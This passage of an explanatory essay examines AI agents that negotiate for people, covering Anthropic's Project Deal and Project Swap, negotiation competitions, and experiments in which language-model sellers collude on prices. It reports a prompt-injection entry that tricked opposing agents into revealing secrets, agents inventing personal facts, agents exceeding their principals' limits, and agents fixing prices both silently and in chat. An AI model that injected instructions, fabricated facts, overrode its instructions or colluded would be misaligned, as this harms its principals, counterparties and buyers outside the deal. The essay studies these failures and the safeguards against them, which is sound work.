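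The test should therefore end by letting principals see the results and rewrite their agents' instructions, again and again, until nobody wants another change. Ideally the principals would be real people with something at stake, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, where employees' agents traded their belongings. If the agents still secured 95% after everyone had tried to gain by shading, they would have overcome the problem, perhaps by predicting values well or by proving them. If the figure fell to 84% or below, the agents had succeeded earlier because principals had not yet learned to exploit honest agents.

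## Do AI agents serve the people they represent, and serve them equally?

Principals can correct a bad agent only if they can tell how well it is serving them. Most experiments can't show whether people would notice poor service, because the researchers made up the principals' preferences. However, Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of real people.

### Sixty-nine people and their agents

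In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat software, and could not consult the people they represented. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

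Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods according to the results of only one market, an all-Opus one, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer.

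Anthropic estimated how much difference the stronger model made:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, possibly by luck |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap. But the price estimates cover only items that sold, so they may overstate how well Opus haggled if it also picked better deals to pursue.

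A higher price only moves money from one employee to another. Opus users' extra deals could have created value, but they may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199, so there is no sign that giving everyone a better agent increased trade.

### Who noticed?

Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results before revealing which market was real or how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. People rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their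 disadvantage.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be from about two-fifths to three-quarters. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so an average near 4 could result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And someone who mainly wanted to get rid of things may not have cared about an extra $3.

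Even an attentive user would have struggled to see the difference, because the average participant took part in only five or six deals in each market. If the prices of similar items typically vary by $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent, a user would need about 130 deals with each of two agents to be reasonably sure of a $2.50 difference between them. Anthropic could measure the gap because it sold the same items several times, which nobody can do in an ordinary market.

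The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with their colleagues for small stakes. One asked his agent to make him seem "nice and not a haggler". People like this are probably easier to please than tenants or job applicants, so we can infer little from their satisfaction about how others would feel. The finding that stronger agents get better prices is more likely to hold elsewhere, though the size of the gap may differ. People would also watch the sale of a house much more closely than a small deal like the sale of 19 ping-pong balls in the real market.

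A smaller gap could still matter in an expensive purchase. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have with an agent as good as the seller's. The same percentage on a £300,000 home would cost the buyer £6,000.

### Ruthless agents and friendly ones

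In Project Deal, people couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Anthropic notes, however, that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

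Anthropic tested instructions more directly in a second market, described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each person talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded for them. Anthropic later re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions.

*AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article (Colliander, 2026), describes an Anthropic experiment with 201 employees in which AI agents bargained over books. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent's model from Haiku to Opus improved its results by six times as much.

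凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. The colleague who didn't want to be a haggler would probably have approved. Someone else might have been annoyed that her agent gave up her favourite book for a stranger when Anthropic, not she, had told it to be generous.

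A much larger study seems at first to favour friendliness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each agent met every other agent twice. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the whole competition.

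Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each agent's instructions for warmth, such as showing sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance, such as pressing its own demands. Warm agents earned more on average because they reached more deals, but in deals over a job or a flat, they earned fewer points than colder agents did. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal, but their negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations more often ended without a deal.

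Some invented figures for the factory filter show how this can happen. Suppose there is a gain of 300 to divide. A warm agent gets its principal 120 from each deal and completes 95% of them, while a dominant one gets 150 but completes 70%:

| Agent | Principal's gain per deal | Principal's average gain | Average gain for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 120 | 114 | 285 |
| Dominant | 150 | 105 | 210 |

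The warm agent is better for its own principal and much better for the two sides together, but a principal who compared only completed deals would pick the wrong agent.

The competitors wrote their own instructions, so those who chose a warm style may also have been better at writing instructions in general. Anthropic chose the instructions in Project Swap, so that experiment is better evidence of the effect of instructions, though its setting was friendlier. The two results are also compatible, because warmth is mostly a matter of manner, and an agent can be warm while pursuing its aims ruthlessly.

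Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people would endorse a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents left the other side more satisfied. Those satisfaction ratings came from AI agents and correlated with human ratings at 0.576, so they explained about a third of the variation in the human ratings. If people respond the same way, a pleasant agent could get them to accept terms they would reject if they knew the alternatives.

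### When the agent gets its principal wrong

An agent can't act on preferences it doesn't know. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent had inferred from the conversation. Given any two books, the agent and the participant agreed on which was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This means that an agent choosing between two books would pick the one its principal liked less about four times in ten, though Anthropic reasonably calls the result surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and less because they traded badly. Stronger bargaining would not fix this lack of knowledge. Longer interviews might, but they would take up the time that agents are supposed to save.

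In Project Deal, one agent correctly guessed its principal's taste in snowboards but bought him the exact model he already owned, because it didn't know he had one. Agents also made things up. While arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent explained a slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog went well, but an agent that invented facts about a tenant's income or a worker's experience could get its principal into serious trouble.

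An agent sometimes acts against its principal's stated wishes. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount, but only to $900, and committed the buyer to pay it. In Bergemann and colleagues' 15,000 negotiations, some agents accepted deals at a loss, against their instructions. Payment software with a fixed limit could prevent both mistakes if the principal sets the right limit.

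### When the supplier wants something else

Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to design, deploy and monetise agents. How a firm makes its money affects which deals it wants its agents to make.

Suppose the neighbour would pay at most 600 for the filter, and the factory owner asks for 580. If her agent accepts, she gains 20. If it holds out, there is a 70% chance that the owner will settle for 450 and a 30% chance that the talks will fail, so she gains 105 on average. But if the agent's supplier takes 2% of every sale, the supplier earns more when the agent accepts (11.60) than when it holds out (6.30 on average).

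Human agents on commission face the same temptation. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson studied home sales around Chicago. Estate agents who sold their own homes left them on the market about nine and a half days longer than similar homes they sold for clients, and got about 3.7% more.

A different fee can bring the supplier's interests closer to the neighbour's. If the supplier took a tenth of whatever she saved below her limit of 600, it would earn 2 if the agent accepted and 10.50 on average if the agent held out. However, the supplier would then profit if the agent overestimated how much the smoke bothered her. With a recorded limit of 800, a price of 450 would look like a saving of 350, and she would pay a fee on 200 that she hadn't saved.

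Project Deal couldn't test for such conflicts, because Anthropic supplied all the agents and took no cut of the sales. A commercial test could compare what the same model recommends under different fees. A supplier that steered only some of its users, or only in a few kinds of deal, would be harder to detect.

### When the opponent manipulates it

Even a loyal, well-informed agent may reveal its principal's secrets. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some competitors used prompt injection, writing messages that the other side's model mistakes for instructions. MIT Sloan, the business school where Vaccaro did the research, describes an entry called "Inject+Voss" that told opposing agents certain information would "not be visible to me" and asked them to be as honest as possible. It then used what they revealed and did very well, particularly at claiming value for itself.

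In the filter example, if the owner's agent extracted the neighbour's limit of 600, it could take almost the whole gain, and the deal would still pass any check for losses. The neighbour would probably not accept the deal if she knew how the agent had learned her limit.

One defence is to hide the limit from the agent. The neighbour could store her 600 in a separate program that reports only whether a proposed price is acceptable. An opponent could still trick the agent into testing 500, 550, 590 and so on, so the program would have to allow only a few tests. The agent would also bargain less well, because it wouldn't know how far a price was from her limit.

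Agents could instead reveal nothing, but that can make the best trade harder to find. When agents swapped apples and pears, knowing each other's preferences helped them find it, but knowing exact values let one side demand more. A sensible rule for those markets would let an agent say what it wants most but not how much it would pay.

### How far should an agent consider the other side?

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome. 凤凰网 says the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another, including how often an agent should check with its principal. The company also wants agents to be suspicious of other agents without becoming paranoid. Colliander adds that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task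 and rules, much like a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawyers' own rules give the other side only limited protection. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to other people, but an official comment explains that claims about the lowest settlement a client would accept don't normally count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore bluff about a client's price limit but may not lie about whether a filter works. If AI agents followed the same rule, buyers could rely more on what sellers' agents told them about the goods, but each side would still hide its price limit.

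Some critics would want agents to do more than avoid lying, because when two loyal agents of unequal ability bargain, the weaker agent's principal loses money that the stronger agent could easily leave her. However, an agent that gives away its own principal's money to be fair is making a gift that its principal didn't authorise. A gift of 0.02 in a book swap hardly matters, but in a salary negotiation the principal would reasonably expect to make that decision herself.

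An agent has more reason to consider other people when they share something with its principal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users on everyday tasks, such as a group food order or a shared computing budget. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted, and some teams stalled as they grew.

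Appointing a leader and clearly stating priorities helped agents share a budget better. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than trying again did. None of these modest rules required an agent to sacrifice its principal's interests. A single agent acting for everyone may do better still, but people with opposing interests, such as a tenant and a landlord, would have good reason not to share one.

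### Would competition remove bad agents?

Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, because switching will be easy. This probably works for obvious failures, since the man with two snowboards and the buyer with the $900 phone both know what went wrong.

Competition works less well when users can't see what they have lost. A seller who gets $38 for her bike doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. Even when the Project Deal participants saw such results side by side, they couldn't know that a weaker model was responsible. If users can't judge the prices their agents get, suppliers may compete on things users can judge, such as speed, a low fee or a pleasant manner.

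The optimists can answer that users don't have to find the differences themselves. Few drivers can judge a car's safety, but they can read crash-test results. An independent tester could similarly re-run the same negotiations with different agents, as Anthropic did, and publish the prices each one obtained. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

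Testing is a good way to find differences in bargaining skill, which are easy to measure over many negotiations. It is less convincing as a way to check whether agents stay loyal in unusual cases. A tester can't easily know how much a particular resident values quiet evenings, and a supplier might make its agents behave better when it suspected a test.

Good information about agents also wouldn't make them equal. Suppose two Haiku agents would agree on a price of $20. By Anthropic's estimates, a seller who upgraded to Opus would get $22.68, and a buyer who upgraded would pay $17.55. If both upgraded, the price would be $20.23. If Opus cost $1 more per deal and affected only the price, both would have a reason to buy it. The price would then be almost the same as before, but each would have paid the extra dollar. If only one could afford Opus, the other would lose about $2.50 on every deal.

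Vaccaro suggests that strong models could give skilled representation to people who can't afford a lawyer or a broker, but could also widen the gap in bargaining power if the strongest go mainly to the rich. The publicly funded agents that Krier proposes would help only if they were about as good as the agents they bargained against. If a voucher bought everyone Haiku, its users would still be at a disadvantage to anyone with Opus, a stronger model, and many of them might never find out.

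## What happens to people outside the deal?

Even if every agent were loyal and equally skilful, a deal could harm people who had no part in it. In the earlier example, piping the factory's fumes behind a hill made the owner and the neighbour 500 better off between them but cost a village 800. If lawyers charged 600 to arrange that deal, the owner and the neighbour would not make it, and the village would keep its clean air. They would make it if agents could arrange it for almost nothing.

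Easier bargaining could also help the village, if the village can take part. The owner and the neighbour would gain 300 from the filter and 500 from the pipe, so the village could pay them a little over 200 to choose the filter, which would save the village 800. But easier bargaining endangers outsiders who can't take part.

### A bargain against the buyers

Price fixing is a bargain among sellers at their customers' expense. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 4 to make. Competition pushes the price down to 4, and customers buy 6 units. The first unit is worth almost 10 to them and the last about 4, so the buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. If the sellers instead agree on a price, their combined profit is (p − 4)(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 7.

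| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Joint price | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The buyers lose 13.5 and the sellers gain only 9. The other 4.5 is lost because customers no longer buy three units that they valued at more than cost. The deal is still the best one available to the sellers.

Such deals often collapse because members cheat. If two sellers charge 7, each earns 4.5 per period. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns almost 9, until the other notices and permanently cuts its price to 4. Cheating therefore pays only if a seller values next period's income at less than half of this period's. With ten sellers, each earns only 0.9 by cooperating, so cheating pays for a seller who values next period's income at less than 90% of this period's.

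If rivals take a year to notice a price cut, some sellers may find cheating worthwhile. If their agents notice within a minute, almost none will, because income a minute from now is worth practically as much as income now. The sellers don't have to talk, because each has reason to keep charging 7 if it expects the others to punish a cut.

### Paying sellers to compete

A supporter of Coase could reply that the buyers should pay the sellers to compete. Any payment between 9 and 13.5 would leave both sides better off than the joint price does. If the buyers paid 11, they would end with 7 instead of 4.5, and the sellers would have 11 instead of 9.

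To do this, the buyers would need a coalition, and each would rather let the others pay, like the households that left their neighbours to buy the filter. They would also have to know that the sellers were colluding, which they couldn't tell from the price alone, because 7 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 7 to make. And they would need a way to hold the sellers to a price of 4 after paying them. A successful payment might also encourage sellers elsewhere to form cartels in the hope of being bought off.

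If all this worked, the outcome would be efficient, but the buyers would have 7, compared with 18 if the law had stopped the cartel. Many buyers would reasonably ask why they had to pay for competition.

### Do AI agents collude?

The best-known experiment is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't given information on how demand responded to price. Competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

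Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. When the instructions repeated the goal of making a profit, the selling agents earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower. Fish and colleagues also rewound some of the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, so plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of the reason prices were high.

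Newer models behave similarly to GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, the average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. On the same scale, *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that two Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers reached 98% and two GPT-5 sellers reached 56%. Adding a third seller reduced these figures to 36% for Claude and 27% for GPT-5, but the three-seller results varied a lot and come from only six runs per model.

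Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers and also measured what happened to buyers. The agents were the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each company allowed, and Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, 0% extra profit means competition and 100% means monopoly, while buyers keep 100% of their surplus under competition and 0% under monopoly:

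| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit | Surplus buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

Agents can harm buyers by pricing badly as well as by colluding skilfully. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had all happened to open with, and described this costly mistake as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

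Buyers did best when all four models competed, but mixing models doesn't reliably protect them, since the most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude. Among real sellers, Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations were local rivals, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That software was not based on language models.

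Prices also depend on what the agents can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents selling identical goods, where textbook theory predicts a price close to cost. Agents that saw every past price and set a new one each round kept prices high. Others chose a spread of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, based on summaries of past results, and drove prices down to almost the competitive level. When Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market for differing products, hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history had the largest effects.

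Hiding prices from rivals is difficult when customers have to see them, but a different kind of competitor can help lower prices. In another of their tests, a learning program called coin betting priced just below a language model and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the language model gave up its high price, and both prices fell.

Agents that can talk to each other sometimes form open cartels. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a simulated market with an optional chat channel, where models from every major developer agreed on minimum prices. One agent proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and promise not to undercut. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes a similar case in Vending-Bench, a test in which AI agents run vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common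 prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

In the pricing experiments, a formula decided how much customers bought, so the buyers had no agents and could not organise in response. Agents acting for real buyers might compare every seller and reward any that cut prices. They would also make it easy for the other sellers to find out about the cut.

### People who cannot bargain

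Shoppers could at least hire agents if they knew there was a problem. Other outsiders are harder to represent.

Suppose a truck crossing Krier's city can take either of two streets, each with 100 households. On the first, it does 2p of harm to each household, and 90 of them have agents, so the fee is £1.80. The second street is narrower and the truck does 4p of harm to each household, but only 20 have agents, so the fee is 80p. The truck takes the second street and does £4 of harm instead of £2. Traffic would collect wherever the fewest people had agents. A city could prevent this by giving every household a basic agent automatically, or by charging trucks for the harm they do to all households.

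An agent can't bargain over a harm that neither it nor its principal knows about. If nobody on the street knows that diesel fumes aggravate asthma, their agents will ask too little for letting trucks in. The truck company may know more, but it has no reason to tell them. An agent that followed medical research and air-quality readings could do a lot of good by warning people about harms they would never have noticed. But it couldn't easily warn them about a secret deal, such as an agreement between two landlords' agents to keep rents high.

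Future people can't instruct an agent. Suppose a farming town could earn 100 by draining its underground water, but this would cost the town's residents 300 fifty years from now. At 3% interest, that future 300 is worth about 68 today. A trustee who borrowed on behalf of the future residents, and left them to repay the loan, could therefore offer the town only 68 to save the water, so the town would refuse and drain it.

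This might be acceptable if the town put 68 of its 100 into a fund, because the fund would grow to 300 and cover the loss. But the future residents aren't there to insist on it, and the town may spend everything. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, since creating the fund would take money from people alive now, but the future residents would have little reason to accept the outcome without the fund.

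### Liability and competition law

If the village behind the hill could sue for its 800, the owner and the neighbour would have to count that harm as their own. The pipe gains the pair 500 and the filter 300, so they will choose the filter if they think the chance of having to pay the 800 is more than one in four. This is a strong argument for liability where the victims can find out what happened and who did it.

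Price fixing is harder to catch. If sellers gain 9 from a cartel and regulators detect one cartel in ten, the penalty has to exceed 90 to deter the sellers. Competition law also generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and the silent agents in these experiments never made one. The chat-room cartels would be much easier to prosecute. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* adds that regulators have prepared mainly for algorithms that share data, while language-model agents can coordinate through language.

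Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This suggests that prosecutors will expect firms to understand their pricing agents, though the speech doesn't change what the law prohibits. Even a well-meaning shopkeeper may find it hard to comply. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

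The evidence is mixed on whether firms can prevent collusion by telling their agents not to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language-model sellers respond to such an instruction, even when it doesn't explain how to avoid collusion. But Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Prohibiting collusion in the sellers' instructions did not reduce it, while an outside enforcement mechanism did.

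Auditors could also read the agents' written reasoning. Lee and Park tested whether the reasons agents gave for their prices matched what drove those prices. GPT-5's reasons matched best, yet it still kept prices above the competitive level, so honest explanations don't guarantee competitive prices. But the Claude models wrote openly about cooperating while they did it, and an auditor who read what they wrote could have caught them. Lee and Park are right that regulators also need to examine the prices themselves.

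That requires knowing the sellers' costs, because a high price may only reflect an expensive product. A regulator who looked only at profits would have cleared Lee's GPT sellers, even though their customers did worse than under a monopoly. Regulators may also struggle to decide whom to punish. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini agents kept the price up at about 1.85, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and earned more. A regulator that fined the price leaders would therefore punish the sellers that gained less.

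### A separate market for agents

Krier also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which gives more weight to the dangers of agent markets than his essay does. The main risk it describes is that many limited agents, by trading skills and services, could together become as capable as artificial general intelligence without anyone noticing. It proposes four layers of protection: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

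The market would be a sandbox, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check payments, code and messages before these affected anything outside. The plan also includes audits and a system for tracking agents' reputations.

Separation is a good defence against a market crash or a runaway program, but it does much less against a deal whose purpose is to affect people outside. If the sellers' agents agree on a price of 7 inside the sandbox, customers outside still pay 7. A person checking the transaction would see an ordinary price and approve it, and nobody could afford to have a person check every 2p fee on Krier's street.

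Reputation scores could even strengthen a cartel, because the other sellers would see a seller that always keeps to the joint price as a more reliable partner than one that undercuts them. The scores would protect outsiders only if they counted harm to outsiders, and somebody would first have to measure that harm.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single layer to be enough, but they argue that the layers will work well together if they tend to fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses a fifth of harmful deals and their failures are independent, only 0.16% of harmful deals get past all four. If every layer misses the same deals, a fifth get through. Collusion seems closer to the second case unless at least one layer compares prices with costs, because a collusive price can otherwise look normal to all of them.

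### Licensing books to AI companies

Copyright is a more concrete test of these protections. Jurcys and Fenwick imagine a novelist, Alice, whose agent lets people analyse her books free for non-commercial purposes and charges $0.10 for commercial use. When an AI company's agent requests a passage, the two agents agree on terms in a fraction of a second. This could let writers who now get nothing sell small licences.

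Jurcys and Fenwick recognise that agents for platforms, intermediaries or creators might collude and shut out smaller rights holders. In an auction experiment by Fish and colleagues, two bidding agents often offered well below what the item was worth to them when their instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits. AI companies' agents could hold down Alice's fees in the same way. If authors' agents fixed a high fee instead, the companies would license fewer books, and readers who had no part in the deal would get worse answers from their AI systems.

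But authors may have good reasons to bargain together, just as Krier's residents did when they named a single price to the factory. Whether a joint price helps the buyer depends on whether the buyer needs everyone's permission. Suppose an AI company would buy 10 − p licences at a total price of p per licence, and licensing costs the authors nothing. If each licence needs the consent of two co-authors who set their fees separately, each charges 3.33, for a total of 6.67. If they set one price together, they charge 5, so they earn more and the company pays less per licence. But if the two authors wrote rival novels and the company needs only one, competition would push the fee towards 0, and a joint price would raise it to 5.

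Alice might still want to bargain jointly with rival novelists. Jurcys and Fenwick accept that one work among millions often adds almost nothing to an AI model's training, so she may earn nothing by bargaining alone. Courts or regulators applying competition law would have to decide whether helping authors like her justifies the higher price.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose several safeguards. Agents would keep records of their negotiations and disclose basic information, and Alice's agent would have to put her welfare ahead of completing a deal. An oversight body could review large operators' algorithms for signs of price fixing. The negotiation records would expose a cartel formed in a chat channel. But reviewing an algorithm by itself would probably miss silent collusion, since the agents that Fish and colleagues tested colluded without being told to. The reviewers would need to run each agent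 against its likely rivals, because the same model can behave very differently depending on which agents it faces.

Two proposed safeguards might make collusion easier. Publishing benchmark licensing terms would help Alice see whether an offer was fair, but it would also show publishers' agents what their rivals charge. The other safeguard, a "most favoured nation" rule, entitles every customer to the best price that anyone gets. Suppose a publisher has ten customers paying 7 each and could win an eleventh by charging 6. The new customer would bring in 6, but under the rule the publisher would also have to refund 1 to each of the other ten. It would lose 4 overall, so it keeps the price at 7.

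### Agents for outsiders

An institution can sometimes bargain for people who have no agents of their own. In Jurcys and Fenwick's scheme, a school or library would have an agent that bought access for all its students or readers, so nobody would need a personal budget. This works because the library already exists, has money and knows roughly what its readers want.

Somebody would have to appoint an agent for the village behind the hill, and that agent would need more than a right to object, because the owner and the neighbour would build the pipe anyway. If the agent could veto the deal, it could hold out for most of the gain, and a project that affected fifty villages would face fifty possible holdouts. A right to compensation avoids both problems. The owner and the neighbour would choose the filter if they otherwise had to pay 800, and no village could block a project worth more than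 the harm it did. However, each village's agent would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm, so a court or regulator would have to check its claims.

The agent would also need to learn about deals in time, so the parties would have to disclose any that might affect others. For billions of tiny trades, it would be more practical to disclose only the general pattern, such as how many trucks use each street.

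Somebody would have to pay the agent and check its work. If the factory owner paid, the agent might go easy on the factory, so public money would be safer. The villagers could complain about a bad agent once they saw the smoke, but an agent for the future residents of the farming town could neglect them for fifty years before any of them could complain.
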